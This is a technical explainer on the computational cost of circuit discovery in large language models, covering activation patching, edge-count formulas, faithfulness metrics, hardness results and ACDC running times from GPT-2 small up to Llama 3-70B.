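# The computational cost of finding circuits in language models with billions of parameters

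## What circuit discovery does and what it costs to run a large model

Circuit discovery is the search for the small set of components and connections in a trained neural network that produces a particular behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms a network has learned. Many of its methods were developed on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers now want to apply them to models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The computation required rises much faster than the parameter count, because a larger model has more components to test and each test takes more work.

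Most of what follows uses one example, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given the words "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a bottle of milk to", a competent model continues with "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, which ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "Mary" has occurred twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

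### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and Llama 3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

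Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each earlier one. How well the query matches each key determines that token's weight, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. The MLP processes one token at a time, passing the token's vector through a wide layer of neurons.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which every later layer reads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the heads of a layer also act independently and add their outputs separately. Write y₀ for the token's starting vector, yⱼ for the output of component j and fᵢ for the computation that component i performs. Then, leaving aside a rescaling step at each layer's input,

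yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + the sum of yⱼ over all components j in earlier positions of the stack)

A head in the last layer takes direct input from a head in the first, because the earlier head's output is still in the sum. In graph terms, a node is a unit such as a head or an MLP layer, and an edge is a direct connection from one node's output to a later node's input. Each edge is one term in one of these sums. A circuit is a subgraph that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task.

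Researchers choose how finely to divide the graph. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave the query, key and value of each head separate incoming edges. This distinction matters in the IOI circuit, where the heads that turn attention away from "Mary" act on the name movers' queries. Other studies use single neurons as nodes, or treat each head as a separate node at each token position. Finer graphs locate a behaviour more exactly but have far more edges, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

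### Activation patching

A researcher can test whether a component matters by changing its output and measuring how the model's answer changes. The crudest way is to set the output to zero, which removes everything the component carries, including information about grammar or language unrelated to the question. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the output with the value the component produces on a different, closely matched prompt.

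The clean prompt shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is a version of it with a different answer. Here the corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a bottle of milk to", which changes the answer from "John" to "Mary". Patching one head takes three forward passes, as *PatchLens* (2026) describes for the general case. The first runs the corrupted prompt and saves the head's output, the second runs the clean prompt for comparison, and the third runs the clean prompt again with the saved output in place of the head's own. If the model's preference for "John" shrinks, the head carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The first two passes can be reused for every node, so testing n nodes on one pair of prompts takes n + 2 passes.

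The choice of corruption affects what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several corruptions for this task. Swapping in new names while keeping the grammar shows where the model represents the names. Using three unrelated names, so that none repeats, shows which components detect the repetition. The experiment cannot detect a component that behaves identically on both prompts, however much the model depends on it.

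The results also depend on which run receives the inserted activations. Inserting corrupted activations into the clean run shows which components the behaviour depends on, while inserting clean activations into the corrupted run shows which are enough to restore it. Suppose either of two heads can name John on its own. Corrupting one changes nothing, because the other still produces the name, but restoring one brings the answer back. Real models contain such redundancy. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the name only when the regular name movers are disabled.

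Patching an edge from node j to node i gives the corrupted value of yⱼ only to node i, and every other node receives the clean value. This distinguishes cases that look the same under node patching. For example, head A may affect the output only through head B, or it may affect the output directly while B merely amplifies the signal. Corrupting A as a whole lowers the score in both cases, but corrupting just A's direct edge to the output lowers it only in the second.

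Testing one place at a time can miss interactions between places. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this in an idealised setting where components combine through simple polynomial formulas. When the connections between components are linear, single patches cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of the cubic formulas considered if two sites interact, and 71.4% if five do. Testing pairs would detect some of what single patches miss, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing every pair would take 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 tests, compared with 144 for single heads.

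### Faithfulness

Once a search has produced a candidate circuit, the researcher has to test it as a whole. The usual test is to run the model on the clean prompt while giving every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt, so that information about the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. Faithfulness is how closely the resulting output matches the full model's. The test takes only three passes per pair of prompts: one corrupted, one patched, and one of the full model for comparison.

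Two measures of closeness are common. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, and the logit difference is here the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". In GPT-2 small it averages 3.56 over IOI sentences. The circuit of Wang and colleagues recovered 87% of it, or about 0.87 × 3.56 ≈ 3.1. The alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full model's probabilities P with the circuit's probabilities Q over the whole vocabulary:

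KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t))

Logit difference isolates the choice between the two names, which is usually the behaviour being studied. However, some heads lower the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's, so a circuit that omits them can score above 100%. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, so it penalises departures in either direction, but it also registers changes unrelated to the names.

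Either number depends heavily on how the researcher disables the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested the IOI circuit under several reasonable procedures. The original 87% came from replacing whole nodes with their average activations. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead, at the same token positions, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores also varied widely between sentences. A faithfulness figure for a large model therefore means little unless the procedure is reported with it, and comparing how much compute two methods need to reach equal faithfulness requires using the same procedure for both.

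### Counting operations

Compute is measured in FLOPs, floating-point operations such as additions and multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the source of the usual estimate, puts a forward pass at about 2N FLOPs per token for a model with N parameters, since each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. It also adds a term for attention, 2 × layers × tokens × width, which grows with the length of the text. The IOI prompt has 16 tokens if each word and the comma count as one. For Llama 3-70B, which has 80 layers and vectors with 8,192 entries, the attention term is 2 × 80 × 16 × 8,192 ≈ 21 million FLOPs per token, compared with 140 billion from the parameters, so it can be ignored for short prompts.

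A backward pass computes gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a quantity inside the network changed slightly. It takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, or 4N operations per token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives this factor of two from the two multiplications the backward pass needs for each weight matrix, one for the gradient of the weights and another of equal size for the gradient of the activations. Circuit discovery doesn't change the model's weights, so it needs only the activation gradients. Software that skips the weight gradients can reduce the backward pass to roughly 2N operations per token.

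The table applies these rules to the 16-token prompt. The sweep patches every head and every MLP layer once for a single pair of prompts. Llama's layer and head counts come from *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* in How To Scale Your Model.

| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3-70B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 70 billion | 600 |
| Nodes (heads + MLP layers) | 12 × 12 + 12 = 156 | 80 × 64 + 80 = 5,200 | 33 |
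| One forward pass (2 × parameters × 16) | 3.7 billion FLOPs | 2.2 trillion FLOPs | 600 |
| Node sweep ((nodes + 2) × one pass) | 0.59 trillion FLOPs | 11,700 trillion FLOPs | 20,000 |

Even so, a node sweep of the larger model is feasible. Sweeping 100 pairs of prompts takes 1.17 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Google's TPU v5p chip performs 4.59 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second at its peak, so at 40% of peak the sweep takes one chip about 6,350 seconds, or an hour and three quarters. (That rate assumes large batches; short prompts run one by one would use the chip much less efficiently.) Sweeping edges is harder because there are so many of them. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) counts 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, which is less than a fifth the size of Llama 3-70B.

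### Counting memory

The model must fit in memory before circuit discovery can run. A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes, so the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB, compared with 0.23 GB for GPT-2 small. A TPU v5p has 96 GB of memory, so Llama 3-70B needs at least two just to hold its weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits reduces this to 35 GB, according to Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026), but it also changes the model slightly, so a circuit found in the compressed version may differ slightly from the original's.

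Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs, so the FLOP rule applies to the parameters that token uses, but memory normally has to hold all of the model's parameters.

Training also requires memory for gradients and for the state of the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into updates. Adam, the common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every trained number. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large training runs into memory, gives a total of 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimizer's averages and a higher-precision copy of the weight. Training all of a 70-billion-parameter model would therefore take 70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 GB, not counting activations. Circuit discovery avoids nearly all of this extra memory. A method that trains one number for each of CodeLlama-13B's 3.88 million edges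 needs only about 3.88 million × 16 bytes = 62 MB for those numbers.

The memory for activations is harder to avoid, because a backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model estimates about 20 stored vectors per token per layer. For Llama 3-70B, one IOI prompt therefore takes 2 bytes × 8,192 values × 20 vectors × 16 tokens × 80 layers ≈ 0.42 GB, and 100 prompts at once take 42 GB.

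Edge-level work can also require more memory. An ordinary forward pass keeps one residual stream, which takes 8,192 × 2 bytes = 16 KB per token. When different nodes receive different mixtures of clean and corrupted inputs, they can no longer share a single sum as input, so Bhaskar and colleagues keep every earlier output separately. Storing the full-width outputs of all 5,200 nodes would take 5,200 × 16 KB ≈ 85 MB per token, or 1.4 GB for the 16-token prompt, and as much again for the corrupted run.

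### Four kinds of cost

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, rates the cost of circuit discovery as "high". That is fair, but a single rating doesn't show that methods differ in which resources they use most, or that a method that uses less of one resource often uses more of another.

Compute per run is the number of FLOPs, or in practice GPU-hours (one graphics processor used for one hour), needed to find one circuit for one task. Researchers can spread this computation over time or over many machines. Peak memory is the most memory a run needs at any one moment. If it exceeds the memory available, the run fails, and allowing more time doesn't help.

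Some preparation is done only once, before researchers look for the first circuit. It consists mainly of training sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that the features are easier to understand than neurons. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer of a frozen model, so covering Llama 3-70B at one point per layer takes 80 of them. That is a lot of compute for a single question, but little per question if a group will ask thousands or can download autoencoders that someone else has trained.

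Adding processors does not directly reduce the human time that circuit discovery takes. Conmy and colleagues describe the standard workflow as choosing a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a way to measure it, then choosing the nodes, and then patching repeatedly to isolate the subgraph. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates only the patching. Someone still has to write matched prompts beforehand and work out what each component does afterwards. To explain the name mover heads, Wang and colleagues examined which tokens the heads attended to, then checked separately that the heads copy names in general. Larger circuits require more of this work. ACDC returned 68 edges for a number-comparison task in GPT-2 small. The circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues found in CodeLlama-13B keep 0.04% of the model's 3.88 million edges, which leaves about 1,550 for a person to explain.

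## How the number of edges grows with layers and heads

CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million edges, a number that follows almost exactly from its 40 layers and the 40 attention heads in each layer. The same calculation works for any standard transformer, so a researcher can work out the size of a search before loading the model.

### Deriving the count

For a model with L layers, each with H heads followed by one MLP, the graph has a node for every head and MLP, one for the token's starting vector (the embedding), and one for the final output. Every node can receive the output of every node before it, so we can count the edges by adding up the number of earlier outputs available at each input.

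Each layer adds H + 1 outputs to the residual stream. Just before layer ℓ, the stream therefore holds 1 + (H+1)(ℓ−1) outputs, including the embedding. Each head reads all of them three times, through its query, key and value inputs, so the heads of layer ℓ have 3H × [1 + (H+1)(ℓ−1)] incoming edges. The layer's MLP reads the same outputs once, and also the H heads of its own layer. The final output reads everything, which takes 1 + L(H+1) edges. Over all layers, the terms (ℓ−1) add up to L(L−1)/2, and the total is

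edges = (3H+1)(H+1)L(L−1)/2 + 3HL + 2L(H+1) + 1

The first term counts edges between different layers and accounts for at least 97% of the total in every model below. The term 3HL counts edges from the embedding to the heads. The rest are edges into the final output, from the embedding to the MLPs, and from heads to the MLP in their own layer.

| Model | Layers × heads | Edges between layers | All other edges | Total |
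|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 37 × 13 × 66 = 31,746 | 745 | 32,491 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 16 × 32 | 97 × 33 × 120 = 384,120 | 2,593 | 386,713 |
| Llama 3-8B | 32 × 32 | 97 × 33 × 496 = 1,587,696 | 5,185 | 1,592,881 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 × 25 | 76 × 26 × 1,128 = 2,228,928 | 6,097 | 2,235,025 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 40 × 40 | 121 × 41 × 780 = 3,869,580 | 8,081 | 3,877,661 |
| Llama 3-70B | 80 × 64 | 193 × 65 × 3,160 = 39,642,200 | 25,761 | 39,667,961 |

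*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small and 386,713 for Llama 3.2-1B, which match the formula exactly. For CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues report 3,872,820, which is 4,841 fewer than the formula gives. Their count presumably leaves out the edges from the embedding, since there are also 4,841 of those (3 × 40 × 40 to heads, 40 to MLPs and one to the output).

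### Why the count outruns the parameters

A large model with L layers and H heads per layer has about 1.5 × L² × H² edges. If the number of heads per layer stays fixed, doubling the layers roughly quadruples the edges. But designers tend to add heads as they add layers. GPT-2 small, Llama 3-8B and CodeLlama-13B all have as many heads per layer as layers, so their edge counts are about 1.5 × L⁴. Going from GPT-2 small's 12 layers to CodeLlama-13B's 40 should multiply the edges by (40/12)⁴ ≈ 123, and the actual factor is 119. Llama 3-70B has somewhat fewer heads per layer than layers, but it still has 1,221 times as many edges as GPT-2 small, with 600 times as many parameters.

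Each layer's weight matrices grow with the square of the vector width, which is the number of heads (H) times the size of a head. For heads of a given size, parameters therefore grow as L × H², where L is the number of layers, compared with L² × H² for edges, so a deeper model has more edges per parameter.

A model with more parameters can have fewer edges. Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, includes a 410-million-parameter model with 24 layers of 16 heads and a 1-billion-parameter model with 16 layers of 8 much wider heads. The formula gives the smaller model roughly 230,000 edges and the larger one only 28,000. This difference probably explains an exception in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which compares circuits across the family. Circuits in larger models mostly keep a smaller share of the edges, from 30.9% in Pythia-70m to just 2.8% in Pythia-1.4b.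 The exception is Pythia-1b, where circuits keep 9.1% of the edges, compared with 4.4% in the smaller Pythia-410m. Given the formula's totals, that is about 2,500 edges in Pythia-1b and 10,000 in Pythia-410m.

A search that considered only edges between adjacent layers would miss most of the graph. Of the L(L−1)/2 pairs of layers, only L−1 are adjacent, a fraction of 2/L. In an 80-layer model, 97.5% of layer pairs are non-adjacent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that edges that skip at least one layer make up 62.2% of circuit edges in Pythia-70m and 88.7% in Pythia-410m. Most of that rise comes from the number of layers, because non-adjacent pairs make up 67% of layer pairs in Pythia-70m, which has 6 layers, and 92% in Pythia-410m, which has 24.

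### Heads, shared keys and neurons

The totals above depend on treating each head as one node with three inputs. If the three inputs are merged into one, GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) counts 10,296 in the same model, which is consistent with a graph that includes only the edges from earlier layers into heads, with one input per head (12 × 13 × 66). The paper then divides each edge into 64 directions, which gives 658,944 units to choose from.

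These conventions affect how sparse a circuit appears. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a 785-edge circuit as 2.42% of the graph, which implies a total of about 32,491 edges. With merged inputs, the same circuit would have fewer edges, and the full graph would be about a third as large. Percentages from two papers are therefore comparable only if both count edges the same way.

In Llama 3 models, several heads share one key and one value to save memory, so researchers must choose whether to count each shared input once or once per head. The 8B model has 32 queries per layer but only 8 keys and 8 values, and the 70B model has 64 queries and also has 8 keys and 8 values. If K is the number of keys per layer, counting shared inputs once gives each layer's attention H + 2K inputs instead of 3H. Replacing 3H in the formula gives 805,681 edges for the 8B model and 16,654,201 for the 70B.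 Wu and Barez's figure for Llama 3.2-1B, which also shares keys and values, matches the original formula with 3H. Counting once per head lets a researcher corrupt a shared key for one head and leave it clean for its neighbours. That is a legitimate experiment, but it more than doubles the number of edges in the 70B model's graph, even though heads that share a key always receive the same one when the model runs normally.

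Models have far more neurons than heads. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (80 layers × 32,768 neurons × 1,024 tokens). At a single token, there are 32,768² × 3,160 ≈ 3.4 trillion possible edges between neurons in different layers, where 3,160 is the number of pairs of layers.

Using features from a sparse autoencoder can raise the total further. Dictionaries of 100,000 features at each of 80 layers would allow 100,000² × 3,160 ≈ 32 trillion edges, where 3,160 is the number of pairs of layers. If only 100 features per layer are active on a given token, there are 100² × 3,160 ≈ 32 million edges between active features.

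Searching for nodes rather than edges avoids this quadratic growth. GPT-2 XL has 48 × 25 + 48 = 1,248 heads and MLPs but 2.2 million edges. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes heads and individual MLP neurons in this model, and its IOI circuit keeps an average of 7.5 heads in each of 28 layers, or about 210 heads. But those heads alone could have more than 60,000 query, key and value connections among them, and a list of nodes doesn't show which of these connections the behaviour depends on.

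### Giving each token position its own edges

So far an edge has meant the same connection at every token. In the IOI task this hides a good deal, since a head may do something useful at the second "Mary" and nothing relevant elsewhere. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give every node a separate copy at each position. They also add crossing edges, which link copies of the same head at different positions through its queries, keys and values. If E is the ordinary edge count and T the number of tokens, this makes roughly

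T × E + 3HL × T(T−1)/2

edges. For a 16-token prompt that comes to 572,000 in GPT-2 small and 25.9 million in Llama 3-8B. Haklay and colleagues report averages of 593,474 and 25,746,710 for one version of the IOI task, whose prompts vary in length.

| What counts as an edge | GPT-2 small | Llama 3-8B | Llama 3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input per head | 11,611 | 543,281 | 13.4 million |
| Separate queries, shared keys and values | no sharing | 805,681 | 16.7 million |
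| Three inputs per head | 32,491 | 1,592,881 | 39.7 million |
| Three inputs, each of 16 tokens | 572,000 | 25.9 million | 637 million |
| Three inputs, each of 1,024 tokens | 260 million | 3.2 billion | 48.7 billion |

The larger graph can produce a smaller circuit. If an edge scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, adding the scores makes it look irrelevant. Conversely, an edge with slight effects everywhere can outrank one that is decisive at a single token. Haklay and colleagues measured the cancellation in GPT-2 small by ranking edges with and without it. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while rankings from different samples of the data disagreed on only 3.9%. On a task that requires completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, their position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones with orders of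 magnitude fewer edges. (An ordinary circuit has to include an edge at all positions or at none.)

Averaging edge scores over prompts is harder in a token-level graph, because the fifth token of one sentence may play a different role from the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues divide prompts into labelled spans, such as "first name" or "final preposition", and add up the scores within each span. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can define and apply the spans, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-designed spans. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so sentences that begin "John and Mary" and "Mary and John" needed separate analyses. Spans don't reduce the scoring work, because the method scores every edge of the token-level graph before combining the scores.

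### From edges to subgraphs

A circuit is a subset of a graph's edges, and a graph with E edges has 2^E subsets. For GPT-2 small that is 2^32,491, or about 10^9,781. Even if the circuit must have exactly 1,000 edges, there are more than 10^1,900 options. For Llama 3-70B, the total number of subsets has about 12 million digits.

Every practical method therefore tests or scores edges, of which there are millions, rather than enumerating subgraphs. But edges interact, as Wu and Barez point out, so their effects don't simply add up, and the edges with the largest effects may not form the best circuit of a given size. A cleverer procedure might still find the best subgraph without trying them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether there is one that is fast on every network.

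"The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability" studies networks made only of MLP layers, with neurons as the units. One of its basic problems is to find, for a given network and a single input, a set of neurons within a size limit that gives the same output when the rest of the network is removed. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed circuit is easy to check, but no algorithm can find one in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. A version based on activation patching is also NP-complete. If the circuit must agree with the network on all possible inputs, the basic problem falls into a class believed to be even harder.

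Finding the smallest circuit is intractable in shallow networks too. Under the same kind of assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a nearly smallest circuit, whether that means within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum or within any chosen percentage of it.

A weaker goal, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimality, remains easy. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, though the other neurons may all be superfluous. The search for one starts with a list of the components in any order. The full network passes the faithfulness test and the empty one fails, so if the components are removed one after another, some single removal must turn a pass into a failure. A binary search can find that removal. For Llama 3-70B's 39.7 million edges, this would take about 26 faithfulness tests, since 2^26 ≈ 67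 million. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, the algorithm that removes edges one at a time, works as well as it does because it is suited to this easier problem.

### What worst-case hardness means for trained models

The proofs concern the hardest possible networks, including ones built to encode a difficult puzzle in their weights. Training isn't meant to produce such networks, and a trained model might have regularities that make its circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence is against it, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or needlessly large. That evidence seems weak, since a method can fail because its estimates are crude or its measure of faithfulness is poor, and neither would show that a fast and exact method cannot exist.

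*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies a related problem, deciding which parts of its input a system can do without. Checking even one removal is intractable in the worst case, but known structure can make the problem much easier. For a digit classifier built as a decision tree, Simas settled the question for all 4^16 ≈ 4.3 billion possible inputs by comparing the tree's branches. Nobody has a comparably simple description of a large language model. The number of image blocks the classifier needed also depended on how many inputs the claim had to cover. Eleven of the 16 blocks were enough for 510 test inputs, but 15 were necessary for all possible inputs.

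The hardness results apply to searches over the neurons in a transformer's MLPs. They don't directly cover searches over a graph of attention heads for a circuit that only approximates the model's output, and Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work. Worst-case hardness also doesn't predict the running time on any particular model. But it does mean that researchers studying a 70-billion-parameter model shouldn't expect a proof that a circuit is the smallest one, and that "minimal" in a paper is best read as a claim about the search procedure that produced the circuit.

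### Circuits with provable guarantees

A different kind of proof works for small networks. The usual faithfulness test runs a circuit on sample inputs and can miss failures between them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead use a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a continuous region of inputs. They join the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input, and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. If the bound is within a chosen tolerance, the circuit is faithful everywhere in the region. A similar construction covers every value that the components outside the circuit could take for inputs in a region, so the result no longer depends on one choice of corrupted input.

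The tests used image classifiers from a verification competition, with neurons or convolutional filters as the units. On the CIFAR-10 image set, a sampling-based search took 0.23 seconds and returned circuits of about 16 filters, but only 46.5% of the circuits stayed faithful throughout the surrounding region. The verified search took 2,971 seconds, about 13,000 times as long, and returned circuits of about 19 filters that were all faithful. On handwritten digits, the verified search raised the share of faithful circuits from 19.2% to 100% and the time from 0.31 to 612 seconds.

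Hadad and colleagues also prove a result about the size of the resulting circuits. A search that removes components one at a time can stop too early when two components cancel out, because removing either one makes the circuit unfaithful, while removing both would keep it faithful. This cannot happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores lack that property, but Hadad and colleagues show that their two guarantees together have it under certain conditions. Under those conditions, a single pass through the components yields a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without making it unfaithful.

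That pass needs one verifier query per component. Even at one second per query, it would take 459 days for Llama 3-70B's 39.7 million edges. Hadad and colleagues also acknowledge that verification remains limited for models of that kind. Their procedure for approaching the smallest possible circuit takes more computation, because it searches for small groups of components whose removal breaks the network. They stopped at groups of three. A network with 100 components has 161,700 groups of that size, while 39.7 million edges form about 10²².

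## Testing connections one at a time

Removing components one after another takes much less computation when each test is an ordinary run of the model instead of a proof. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works this way. It measures the effect of an edge directly, by patching it, but gives no guarantee beyond the prompts it uses. It needs roughly one forward pass over the whole set of prompts for every edge in the graph.

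### How ACDC works

Conmy and colleagues start with the complete graph as the candidate circuit and order its nodes from the output back to the input. They run the model once on the corrupted prompts and save every node's output. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Take the next node in the order and pick one edge into it.
2. Give that edge its corrupted value, while all the edges dropped so far keep theirs.
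3. Run the model on the clean prompts and compute the KL divergence from the full model's output, averaged over the prompts.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, drop the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

With G for the full model and H for the current circuit, the search drops edge e if

KL(G‖H without e) − KL(G‖H) < τ

In GPT-2 small, the search begins with the 157 edges into the output: 144 from heads, 12 from MLPs and one from the embedding. On the IOI task, corrupting the edge from a name mover head should raise the divergence noticeably, while corrupting most of the others should hardly change it. The search then moves back through the layers. If it has dropped every edge out of a node, that node can't affect the output, so a program can drop the node's incoming edges without testing them.

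The threshold determines the size of the circuit. With τ = 0.0575, ACDC's IOI circuit contained nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. With τ = 0.00398, the circuit had 443 edges. It included heads that lower the right name's score, which the smaller circuit had missed, but also several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Researchers have no rule for choosing the right threshold in advance, so they usually run the search several times. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tried 11 thresholds for each model, from 0.01 to 0.000001.

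### Why the order matters

Each test starts from the circuit left by earlier tests, so the result can depend on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. Removing the first head doesn't change the output, but the second head is then essential, so ACDC keeps it and returns a circuit with one head instead of two. An early version of ACDC that scored circuits by logit difference was even less stable. The score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during one run, and whether an edge looked useful depended on when it was tested.

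Repeated runs also find different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC on fresh samples of the same task, copying a word from earlier in a random sequence. In Pythia-1.4b, two such circuits shared on average only 38.5% of their combined edges, although they appeared to perform the same computation. Keeping the edges found in at least two of three runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points but took three times the compute.

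The order also makes the search hard to run in parallel. Several GPUs can share the prompts of one test, but the next test cannot start until the program has kept or removed the last edge. A program could test the next hundred edges simultaneously, assuming that all of them will be removed, and discard the results after the first edge it has to keep. That would shorten the search without reducing the number of passes.

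### Measured running times

The nine-head IOI search took Conmy and colleagues 8 minutes on a single A100 GPU. They used 50 prompts and merged each head's query, key and value inputs, which reduces the graph to about 11,611 edges. Some larger searches, which kept more than 10% of the edges, took several hours. In a later timing, ACDC took 18,783 seconds (about 5.2 hours) on GPT-2 small.

The arithmetic alone should take far less time. Testing all 11,611 edges requires 11,611 × 50 prompts × 16 tokens × 2 × 117 million ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. An A100 peaks at about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% of peak this takes 17 seconds. The actual run took 28 times as long, even though it could have skipped many of the tests. Slower 32-bit arithmetic may explain part of the gap, and much of the rest probably comes from how the program patches edges.

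The official ACDC code uses hooks, small functions that interrupt the forward pass at chosen points and change the activations there. GPT-2 small's own operations are so quick that the GPU can spend much of its time waiting for the next instruction. AutoCircuit, a library that Miller and colleagues released, handles all the edges into a node in a single operation. As *How To Do Patching Fast* explains, it stores every node's corrupted output in one large array and every node's current output in another. The input to node i is then

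ordinary input + the sum over earlier nodes j of sᵢⱼ × (corrupted output of j − current output of j)

where sᵢⱼ is 1 for a dropped edge and 0 for a kept one. Testing another edge means changing one of these numbers. Miller and colleagues compared the two programs on a two-layer model with 0.5 million parameters. AutoCircuit was much faster, and its time stayed the same however many edges the circuit kept, while the official code's time depended heavily on that number.

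AutoCircuit also gains part of its advantage by saving the outputs of the layers before the node being tested and rerunning only the later ones. It can do this because ACDC works backwards from the output, so it has not yet changed anything in the earlier layers. The saving is large because nodes near the output have the most incoming edges and the fewest layers left to rerun. At a fraction x of the way through the network, a node's number of incoming edges is roughly proportional to x and a fraction 1 − x of the layers remains, so the average test reruns about a third of the model. *How To Do Patching Fast* acknowledges that this makes the timing an unfair comparison of the patching methods alone. It says the speed ratio should be similar on larger models but does not measure it, because the official code was too slow on GPT-2.

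Even with AutoCircuit, searches of modest models are expensive. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, or just under 10 GPU-hours per circuit. (It counts one input per head, so its largest graphs have 80,581 edges and its circuits between 400 and 3,600.) Each extraction used 1,050 prompts of 21 tokens. Multiplying edges by parameters for each model and adding up the five results gives 1.58 × 10¹⁴, so 15 extractions per model require

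15 × 1,050 × 21 × 2 × 1.58 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second, that is about 72 GPU-hours, and the threshold sweeps add about 13, for a total of about 85. The measured figure is almost nine times that total, although slower GPUs could explain some of the difference.

### Extrapolating to 70 billion parameters

Suppose a researcher runs ACDC with 200 prompts of 64 tokens on GPUs that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second. For Llama 3-70B, one pass over the prompts takes 2 × 70 billion × 12,800 tokens ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or 4.48 GPU-seconds. Testing all 39.7 million edges at 4.48 GPU-seconds each takes about 49,000 GPU-hours. The table applies the same calculation to other models, and to a search that tests each head and MLP once instead of each edge.

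| Model | Edges | All edges | Heads + MLPs | All heads and MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 4 GPU-minutes | 156 | 1 GPU-second |
| Llama 3-8B | 1.59 million | 227 GPU-hours | 1,056 | 9 GPU-minutes |
| CodeLlama-13B | 3.88 million | 896 GPU-hours | 1,640 | 23 GPU-minutes |
| Llama 3-70B | 39.7 million | 49,000 GPU-hours | 5,200 | 6.5 GPU-hours |

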